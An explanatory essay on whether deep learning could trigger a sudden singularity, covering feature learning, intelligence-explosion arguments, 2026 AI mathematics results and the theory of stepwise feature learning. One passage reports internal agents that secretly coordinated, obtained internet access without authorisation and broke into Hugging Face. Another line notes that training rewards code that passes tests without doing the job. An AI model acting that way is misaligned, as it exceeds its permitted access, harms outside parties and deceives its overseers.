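# Could deep learning produce a sudden singularity?

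## Learned features, prediction and the meanings of singularity

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, and it underlies nearly every well-known AI system of the 2020s. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the network's outputs fit the data. The technological singularity is an older and much vaguer idea of a point at which machines become able to improve machines, after which progress escapes the control of the people who started it. Early writers on the singularity mostly reasoned from faster chips or from the prospect of copying a brain. Deep learning is the method that produced capable machines, so we can now ask more narrowly whether anything about how these systems learn, or what they can do, gives grounds for expecting a sudden and transformative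 threshold.

### From hand-built features to learned ones

A spam filter works on numbers computed from an email, and each property it computes and uses is a feature. *Deep Generative Networks For Sequence Prediction* (2018) gives the traditional features for spam filtering as either a "bag of words", which counts each word and ignores the order, or n-grams, which are short runs of neighbouring words.

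Suppose an engineer picks two features, the number of times the word "free" occurs and whether the sender is unknown (1 for yes, 0 for no). The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability of spam with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Both weights start at zero, so every message gets a probability of 0.5. Then a spam message arrives from an unknown sender, with "free" in it twice. The right answer is 1 and the filter predicted 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In this filter, the step is the error times the feature's value times a small constant, say 0.1. The weight on "free" rises to 0.1 and the weight on the sender to 0.05. The same message now scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25, which gives a spam probability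 of about 0.56. After many thousands of messages, the weights stop changing much.

Training set the weights here, but a person chose the features, and training cannot change them. If a spammer writes "fr3e", the first count drops to zero, and no setting of the weights will restore it. Somebody has to notice and write a new feature. This work is called feature engineering, and it was still a large part of machine learning work in 2012. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, called it "important but labor-intensive" and said it was needed because the learning algorithms of the time could not extract the useful information from the data themselves.

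A deep network starts from the raw characters instead. It computes at least one layer of intermediate values from the input x, h = φ(Wx), where W is a table of weights and φ is a simple non-linear function. It then computes its answer from h, much as the old filter computed its answer from the two hand-picked numbers, but W is trainable too. Backpropagation (the chain rule of calculus, run backwards through the layers) works out how much each weight in W contributed to the error, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. If an intermediate value responds a little to both "free" and "fr3e", and that response helps the prediction, training strengthens it without anyone having to think of that feature. This is called feature learning, or representation learning in many papers. With more layers, each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the network can build features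 of words from features of letters, and features of whole messages from features of words.

Deep learning took over only part of the engineer's job. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) summarises machine learning as "Representation + Objective + Optimization", and deep learning automates the first term. In the spam example, people still choose the objective (the spam error), the optimisation procedure, the size and shape of the network, and the data. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) notes that the method saves handwork but needs large datasets and a lot of computing power. So a system that learns its own features does not yet improve its own learning. For that, machines would have to take over the other choices as well.

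### From predictor to agent

The spam filter needs people to mark messages as spam or not. A language model can learn from ordinary text without such labels, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. After "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 has an error of about 1.39, while one that gives it 0.9 has an error of about 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average error over an enormous quantity of text, and in the process the network learns features that improve its predictions. A feature that tracks the subject of a sentence, for instance, makes the next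 verb easier to predict.

After this training, a model does little besides continue text. To turn it into an agent, a system that carries a task through many steps, developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes whole attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The clearest scores come from results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the known answer.

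In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, credit much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of feedback and to synthetic data. Developers are turning to these methods partly because internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. The change also matters for the argument about thresholds, because next-token training rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote, while a checkable reward gives full credit to any solution that passes, even one no human has ever written. How widely this approach can be applied is an open question. An agent doing AI research can make a change, run it and see the result quickly, while progress in biology may have to wait for slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the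 real world.

To use a tool, the model writes a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output to the model as more text. A model with access to a computer can therefore write code, read the error message and try again. Developers can also run many copies at once and let them divide up a job. According to Chan and colleagues, research staff at leading AI companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems. The same paper describes a case in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

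The abilities of such a system depend on its trained weights, its tools, its running time and the number of copies. A large gain could come from any of these, so "the ability of the model" is hard to define, and a reported jump may not come from a change in the weights.

### Where the word comes from

The first recorded use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept speeding up, as if history were nearing "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence, is not about AI and gives no mechanism.

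The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's most capable AI systems do use artificial neural networks.

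*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) divides the argument for a singularity into premises that critics can challenge separately. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers takes "soon" to mean within decades, and assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to go ahead, stops intelligent systems from using their capacities.

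Good's argument depends mostly on its last step, which his wording leaves underdetermined. "Better" could mean better by any amount, and he doesn't specify how long each round takes. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + … add up to four years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into a finite time. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) instead imagines that each generation of machines adds half the improvement of the generation before. The machine then never gets beyond twice its original intelligence, however many times it improves itself. Both scenarios satisfy Good's premises. Which is closer to reality depends on the rate of improvement, which can't be settled by reasoning about what "ultraintelligent"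 means.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the word to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, "a point where our models must be discarded". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and thought that without superhuman minds there would be only a glut of technical riches. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

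In 2010 Chalmers distinguished a loose sense of "singularity" (ever faster technological change with unpredictable results), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity). People still switch between these senses in the middle of an argument.

### Jumps, breaks, feedback and infinities

For weighing evidence about deep learning, four claims need to stay apart.

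One meaning of "singularity" is a sudden jump in the ability of a single trained system. A network fails at a task for most of its training and then starts to succeed within a short period, or a larger model succeeds at a task when the results from smaller models gave no reason to expect it.

A second claim is that the whole field departs from its trend. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of technology, calls this a discontinuity, meaning a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years by which the advance is ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals a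 hundred years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The project counts a discontinuity of ten years as substantial and one of a hundred as large.

A jump in one system's abilities and a break in the field's trend can occur separately. If a network suddenly learns arithmetic halfway through training, the field's best performance doesn't change, because other systems could already do arithmetic. A company that spent fifty times as much as anyone before on one model might well break the trend, even if the model improved gradually during training.

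The yardstick depends on the choice of measure and on somebody's judgement about the shape of the earlier trend. If a century of stagnation ends with a jump to the level the old trend predicted, the discontinuity is zero. Large discontinuities are also harder to achieve where progress is already fast. For a measure that doubles every six months, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, a factor of about a million. A new model could beat everything before it by a factor of a hundred and represent only a little over three years of progress. Finding few discontinuities in AI would therefore be compatible with enormous change.

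The third claim is about feedback, in which AI does part of the work of making better AI, the better AI does more of it, and progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues call the extreme version an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. They focus on the version driven by software alone, since a better model can be used for research almost at once, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. This feedback loop need not involve a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) points out that each step of the loop would be only a little faster than the last, although a quick enough loop would feel much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

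The fourth claim, the mathematical one, is that a quantity in a model becomes infinite at a finite date. Walsh's example is the function 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1, whereas 2^t gets very large but is finite at every date. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) treats it as a sign that the model must stop matching reality some time before that date. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching an infinite value.

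In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the 1/(1 − t) type to two thousand years of world population, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses the episode as a warning, since forecasters now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad is right that the curve's good fit to the past did not justify extrapolating it. But the curve did describe a real acceleration for a long time, and a model of AI progress could likewise be wrong about a final singularity but right about very eventful years before it.

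### Fast is not the same as sudden

A quantity in steady exponential growth rises by the same percentage every year, with no special moment or break, but it can still grow extremely fast. Thorstad calculates that something growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while something that doubles every two years takes twenty. At one doubling every four months, it takes three years and four months. All three curves are equally smooth and appear as straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

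How sudden the growth feels depends on how often one looks. If the quantity that matters doubles every four months, a person who tries an AI system every two years sees a 64-fold change each time, while someone who follows every release sees a series of modest steps. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", and they present an intelligence explosion as a qualitative change from it. Impressive progress on its own is therefore weak evidence for a coming break, because it would look much the same whether or not a break was coming.

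Growth whose rate is slowly rising is also hard to distinguish from a steady exponential early on, because the two curves are nearly the same at first and real data are noisy. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* points out that the usual equations for runaway growth don't show how soon an observer could tell the difference.

Gradual change can also have abrupt consequences. Suppose the cost of having an AI system do some job halves every year. Employers may switch to AI in the year when that cost falls below a human wage. This is one reason to speak of a threshold, even if no system improves suddenly and no trend breaks.

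Thorstad, following earlier authors, defines a singularity hypothesis as specifying a quantity, with the claims that its growth accelerates and that this acceleration ends in a discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. This is a fair statement of what Good and Chalmers had in mind, but as a threshold for calling AI "transformative" it is so high that it could only be confirmed afterwards. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes signs that could be seen earlier. One is evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. This is useful to watch for, but it would show that a feedback loop exists and not how strong it is, since a system that made its own training 1 percent cheaper each year would meet the criterion and change very little.

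Chan and colleagues' definition is easier to use because it is about pace. On this approach, a transformative threshold is a level of AI ability past which progress in AI, or in the science and economy that depend on it, becomes and stays several times faster than before. If AI research went ten times faster, a year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. The threshold is sudden if the speed-up arrives within months, and gradual if it builds up over a decade or more. Crossing it may or may not involve a jump in a single system.

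### What a sceptic can ask

Chalmers thought that if machine learning produced human-level AI, people would probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards, and so go beyond human level. Walsh questions whether this is likely, because being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns tasks. A network trained to recognise speech has learned features of speech, which doesn't show whether it could design a better way of training networks. Walsh also gives the example of humans, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

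In 2016 the record was on Walsh's side. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, and none of those gains had fed back into deep learning itself, which people went on improving by hand. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, likewise objected that the algorithms did not run in the self-improving loop of Good's argument. It added that progress came in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. (That is a reminder that one can accept breaks in the trend and still reject the explosion.)

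That record is out of date. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. So we can no longer say that deep learning contributes nothing to its own improvement. But Chan and colleagues also judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, so a sceptic can give up Walsh's observation and still keep the doubt behind it.

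A careful sceptic today can grant that networks learn features nobody designed, that training on checkable rewards lets them go beyond imitation, and that AI agents do real research. For years, these methods have turned more data, computing power and effort into better systems at a high and fairly steady rate. But good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, and experiments still need time and chips. The sceptic can therefore still ask why the rate should start to rise, and keep rising long enough to fit years of progress into months, before those limits slow it.

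## Does training on prediction limit what a system can do?

Some critics think that a system that learns its features by predicting data cannot start a singularity, whatever the rate of progress. They argue that training fits the system to patterns in past data, and that people choose both the data and the objective. A better successor would need ideas that are in neither, and people would have to keep supplying them. The system could then never design better successors on its own, which Good's argument requires it to do.

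### Versions of the objection

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning, as people mostly used it, was "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns". *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) quotes the remark and extends it to game-playing programs.

Other critics were more specific about what pattern-fitting leaves out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, pointed out that correlations alone generally aren't enough to predict what would happen if we intervened. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, since a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data. He thought a better measure was how little experience a system needs to pick up a new skill. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of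 deep learning, objected to producing answers one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 5,000-token answer is right less than 1 percent of the time.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses this objection against Good's argument. El Louadi calls deep learning "fundamentally gradient-based and myopic", meaning that each training step only reduces the current error, on an objective and a dataset that people chose. Even when systems train against copies of themselves, people define what counts as success and what the search may change. El Louadi adds that human researchers made every major architectural breakthrough from 2023 to 2025, and that experiments in self-improvement produced small gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off.

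### What a predictor can learn from past data

Fitting a model to past data limits it less than it might seem to, because training on prediction can favour a general procedure over memorised examples. For instance, there are about 800 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so no collection of text contains more than a tiny share of their products. A model that only stores the products it has seen will fail on new ones, so a model whose features carry out the multiplication will have a lower error on text it has not seen. Training can produce such a model provided the network is able to represent the procedure and gradient descent finds it.

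Pearl's point holds for a system that only observes. But an agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and reads the result is intervening, and it can do so thousands of times.

LeCun's formula assumes that no error is ever repaired. Suppose an agent works through the same 5,000 tokens in stretches of 100, with a reliable check after each one, and redoes any that fail. If each stretch is right about 90 percent of the time, the job takes about 11 percent more tokens and almost always succeeds. So the formula is a good reason to expect trouble in long tasks without intermediate checks, but it is not a general limit on task length.

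Chollet's version of the argument is stronger, because deep learning still needs far more experience than a person does to learn. That matters most where experience is scarce, and it does not rule out very high ability where developers can generate millions of practice problems.

Training on prediction does limit a system, because a perfect predictor of human writing would also reproduce its mistakes. If we asked it for a proof of a famous open problem, the most likely continuation would be another failed attempt. But it might give a small probability to a correct proof. If that probability is one in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one correct proof. We would still need to recognise a correct proof among the failures. In mathematics, a computer can do this with Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof.

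### Objectives that people choose

Reinforcement learning can make a rare success common. Suppose a model can take either a usual or an unusual approach to a problem, and only the unusual one passes the check. The probability that it takes the unusual approach is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same formula the spam filter used, where z is a number that training can adjust. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when the model picks the unusual approach half the time, about 0.01 when it does so once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it never does.

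Training on pass-or-fail results starts slowly, speeds up once successes become common, and makes almost no progress if they are rare enough. At a success rate of one in a billion, a batch of a thousand attempts will nearly always contain only failures, which give the weights no useful signal. Earlier training on prediction, or on easier problems, first has to make the right approach likely enough to appear in a batch. A single pass or fail at the end of a very long attempt also gives little information about which steps led to the result. And training strengthens whatever passes, including a program written to satisfy the tests without doing the job.

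A system can still surpass people at an objective that people chose. People set the rules of chess, including what counts as winning, and programs trained to win now play far better than any human. People could also choose an objective such as "reach the same error with half the computing power", and a research system could pursue it round after round. El Louadi is right that somebody has to choose the objective, and a badly chosen one could waste much effort. But the loop could run for a long time on an objective that never changes.

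The training procedure is myopic, but the trained system need not be. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced people who plan decades ahead. Reinforcement learning also scores whole attempts, so it can strengthen an early step whose benefit appears only at the end.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

The claim that these systems can't originate anything rested mainly on their track record, which El Louadi follows only to November 2025. Some of the evidence was weak even then. One chart shows model error falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth of computing power, using a scaling law, a smooth formula that links a model's error to its size, data or computing power. The line would look smooth even if a break had occurred. Another chart compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general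 knowledge. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether, under them, a smoothly moving fluid could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it.

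OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search for a proof in unusual detail. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, all using an unreleased model. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

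People steered the agents a good deal. They gave separate groups the versions of the problem that would need a proof and those that would need a disproof. They also set an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the staff used software to collect the best insights from each group and shared them with the others.

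The central strategy also came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Their combined solution needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The AI systems found a way to keep the force smooth.

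Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced results on closely related problems twelve hours before OpenAI did, and they had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, some of what looks like invention would be learning from very recent human work. That would not explain the whole proof, because OpenAI's Euler result needs no outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge's does.

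Outsiders can't tell how much of the model's skill came from prediction and how much from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model. Prediction presumably supplied most of the familiarity with earlier mathematics. The search during the attempt was enormous and is much easier to observe.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, announced in November, appears to have needed less guidance. The conjecture concerns quantum computers that answer yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The proof shows that if this polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read an influential bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until the polynomial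 barely varies. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted it. People had supplied the conjecture, its connection to quantum computing, the research system and several earlier ideas that the proof builds on. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know how much the research system contributed and how much the model did. He also thinks it very likely that people would have proved the conjecture given some more years.

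OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform depend more on earlier work by AI. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 the standard method has needed on the order of N log N operations for N samples. In October OpenAI published a method that saved a tiny power of the logarithm. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the much stronger result of 24 November. In a simple model of computation, where each operation forms a weighted sum of two values already available, the best possible method needs about N times the square root of log N operations. The new paper credits constructions by people, some of them online contributors, but it also builds on OpenAI's own preprints from the autumn. The proof that no method can use fewer operations relies on a theory from a companion paper in the same OpenAI release.

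### How original the results are

A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have got some of the questions in OpenAI's October release wrong. The release included a way to multiply n-bit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Mathematicians had widely believed n log n to be the best possible, according to Harvey (2026), *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. David Harvey co-invented the previous record algorithm, and the new one builds directly on it. OpenAI also proved a result about matrix multiplication, where the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows roughly as n^ω. Many experts were extremely confident that ω was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus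 NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

Some AI proofs involve more invention than others. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, describes the proof as inventing "a completely new bizarre code". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the paper that got a large part of the way to proving the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But a lot of good human mathematics also comes from combining known methods in a way that nobody had managed before.

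I. J. Good's loop requires AI to design better AI, and none of these theorems is a new way of building AI. But they remove the reason for thinking that systems trained this way could never come up with one. A network that can produce a new proof technique might also produce a new training technique, and the only way to learn how often this happens is to test such networks on AI research.

The need for human steering also seems to be falling. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These problems were mostly easier than Navier–Stokes, so the two amounts of computing aren't directly comparable. Leech and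 colleagues report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten attempts produced nothing that OpenAI released. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each result took about eleven times the estimated amount.

### Tasks without a reliable check

That nine-in-ten failure rate is acceptable when a computer can pick out the successes, but the system would be far less useful in a field where somebody has to spend a year finding out which tenth was right. Automatic checks also help during training, by scoring attempts. The best remaining version of the objection is therefore that the gains in mathematics may not carry over to work that lacks such checks.

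Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Without a full formal proof, mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the October results, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Such corrections are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

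The writing in these papers gives some sense of how uneven the skills are. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether anyone can follow it. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and its citations often irrelevant. Harvey tried to read the multiplication paper and soon gave up. Training may have strongly rewarded correctness and only weakly rewarded clarity, which would explain the poor writing, but this is a guess without the training recipe.

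However, Harvey then asked Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, to explain the paper. After many follow-up questions, Harvey came to understand parts of it, and the model answered correctly even on fiddly technical details. The model was evidently good at explaining mathematics to a particular person, which has no automatic check, so ability does carry over to some tasks that can't be checked automatically. Nobody has established how far it carries over, or how much slower progress is on those tasks.

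AI research varies in how quickly its results can be checked. A system can test within hours whether a change to a small network lowers its error, or whether new code runs faster. It takes much longer to learn whether the improvement holds in a model a thousand times larger, and longer still to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Developers can train a second model to imitate expert judgement and use its ratings as a score, but then training will also reward answers that the second model overrates. I expect easily checked work to improve first and judgement to become the bottleneck, which could slow the feedback loop considerably without stopping it.

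### Why great ability need not bring a sudden threshold

Even if the objection fails completely and AI systems come to outdo people at every kind of research, a sudden threshold doesn't follow, because a brilliant result may do very little for the next AI system. For example, Maier calculates that for a Fourier transform of a million samples, replacing the logarithm (roughly 20) with its square root (roughly 4.5) could save a factor of four or five at most. Overheads could wipe out that saving. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the October method faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense".

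The gain also depends on how much of the work the ability covers. If proving theorems made up a tenth of AI research and a machine did that part instantly, research would go only about 11 percent faster, because the other nine-tenths would take as long as before.

Mathematics changed abruptly in 2026. OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. This was a threshold for mathematicians, but we can't infer from a jump in what AI can do for mathematics whether the next model will take less time to build.

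A singularity in the strict, mathematical sense requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord shows that if each pass of the loop takes a fixed time, ability stays finite at every date, however quickly the improvements grow. For example, if every generation took a year and was ten times as capable as the last, ability would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years but would still be finite.

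## Why features are learned in jumps while overall error falls smoothly

A sudden gain could also come within a single training run. Simple networks often learn their features one at a time, each abruptly after a long stretch in which the error barely changes. But the average error of large language models falls along smooth, predictable curves. Both can be true if a model learns very many features at different times. The theory that explains how also gives some idea of what it would take for one jump to stand out.

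### Why a feature arrives late and then quickly

The smallest example has one feature and two weights in a row. The network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a second weight b, so the weights affect its output only through their product ab. If the right value of the product is 1, gradient descent changes a at a rate of b(1 − ab) and b at a rate of a(1 − ab). When both weights start close to zero, each changes slowly because the other is small. As they grow, they speed each other up, until ab gets close to 1 and little error is left to drive the growth.

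In 2014, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found an exact solution for how networks of this kind learn. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version. If the two weights start equal and their product starts at c, the product at time t is 1/(1 + (1/c − 1)e^(−2t)), an S-shaped curve like the one that turned the spam filter's score into a probability. If c is one in 10,000, the product reaches 10 percent of its final value at t = 3.5 and 90 percent at t = 5.7. If c is one in 100 million, the product doesn't reach 10 percent until t = 8.1, but the climb from 10 to 90 percent still takes only 2.2 units of time.

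A model with a single weight has no such plateau, because its weight follows 1 − e^(−t), which rises fastest at the start. So the delay and the sudden rise come from stacking layers, and they can occur even when the data contain no threshold.

When there are several features, each follows its own S-curve, and weaker features take longer to learn. If a second feature has half as strong a signal because its input varies less, every stage of learning it takes twice as long. It is 10 percent learned at t = 7.0, when the first feature is already more than 90 percent learned. The total error therefore falls in steps.

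### How a network finds a feature

In that example, each feature already had its own pair of weights, but a real network has to learn its features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in a network with one hidden layer of neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. Training starts with all the weights very small, so every neuron is "dormant" and contributes almost nothing to the output.

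The direction of a neuron's weights determines which property of the input the neuron responds to. While a dormant neuron's weights are tiny, gradient descent changes their direction much faster than it increases their size. The weights turn towards whichever property correlates best with the residual, the part of the right answer that the network still gets wrong. The overall error hardly changes while this happens.

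The better the correlation, the faster the neuron grows, and eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output. The error then drops quickly as this neuron and all the already active ones adjust together to fit the data. This leaves a smaller residual. The remaining dormant neurons turn towards this new residual, and the cycle repeats.

Kunin and colleagues use this two-step procedure to predict the order, timing and size of the drops. For networks trained on clock arithmetic, which represent numbers as waves of different frequencies, it correctly predicted that the waves with the largest coefficients would be learned first. Their proof that the procedure matches gradient descent exactly covers only diagonal linear networks, which are essentially many copies of the a × b example, in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. In other cases, the evidence for it is that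 its predictions match experiments well.

### Adding up many jumps

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that many such jumps can add up to a smooth curve. In their setting, a two-layer network must learn a sum of features from examples. Each feature depends on one direction in the input, and these directions are at right angles to one another. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The p-th feature has a strength proportional to p^(−b), with b greater than ½.

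Consider one neuron and one feature of strength a. Let q be the squared overlap between their directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. In the simplest case that Ren and colleagues analyse, q grows at a rate of about 8aq² while it is small, so q(t) = 1/(1/q₀ − 8at), where q₀ is the starting overlap. Like Walsh's 1/(1 − t), this formula reaches infinity at a finite time, here 1/(8aq₀). The formula holds only for small overlaps, and q can never exceed 1, so nothing in the network becomes infinite. But that finite time is a good estimate of when the network learns the feature. If q starts at 0.001, it has reached only 0.01 after 90 percent of that time, and nearly all of the learning happens in the short time left.

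The wait is inversely proportional to the feature's strength, so the network learns the p-th feature at a time proportional to p^b. Learning it lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to p^(−2b), the square of the feature's strength. Once the network has learned the first n features, the remaining error is the sum of p^(−2b) over all later features, which is roughly proportional to n^(1−2b). Learning n features takes a time t proportional to n^b, so the error falls as t^((1−2b)/b).

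If b = 1, the strengths are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and the features remove 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on from the error, for a total of π²/6, or about 1.645. The table's unit of time is the wait for the first feature, and the table leaves out random differences in the starting overlaps.

| Feature | Time of arrival | Share of the starting error it removes | Share of the starting error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 61% | 39% |
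| 2nd | 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 3rd | 3 | 6.8% | 17% |
| 10th | 10 | 0.61% | 5.8% |
| 100th | 100 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

The model learns the hundredth feature as abruptly as the first, relative to how long each takes to appear, but the hundredth removes only about 1 percent of the remaining error. After the first few jumps, the error curve is very close to 1/t, where t is training time. Progress also slows, because each halving of the error takes twice as much training as the one before.

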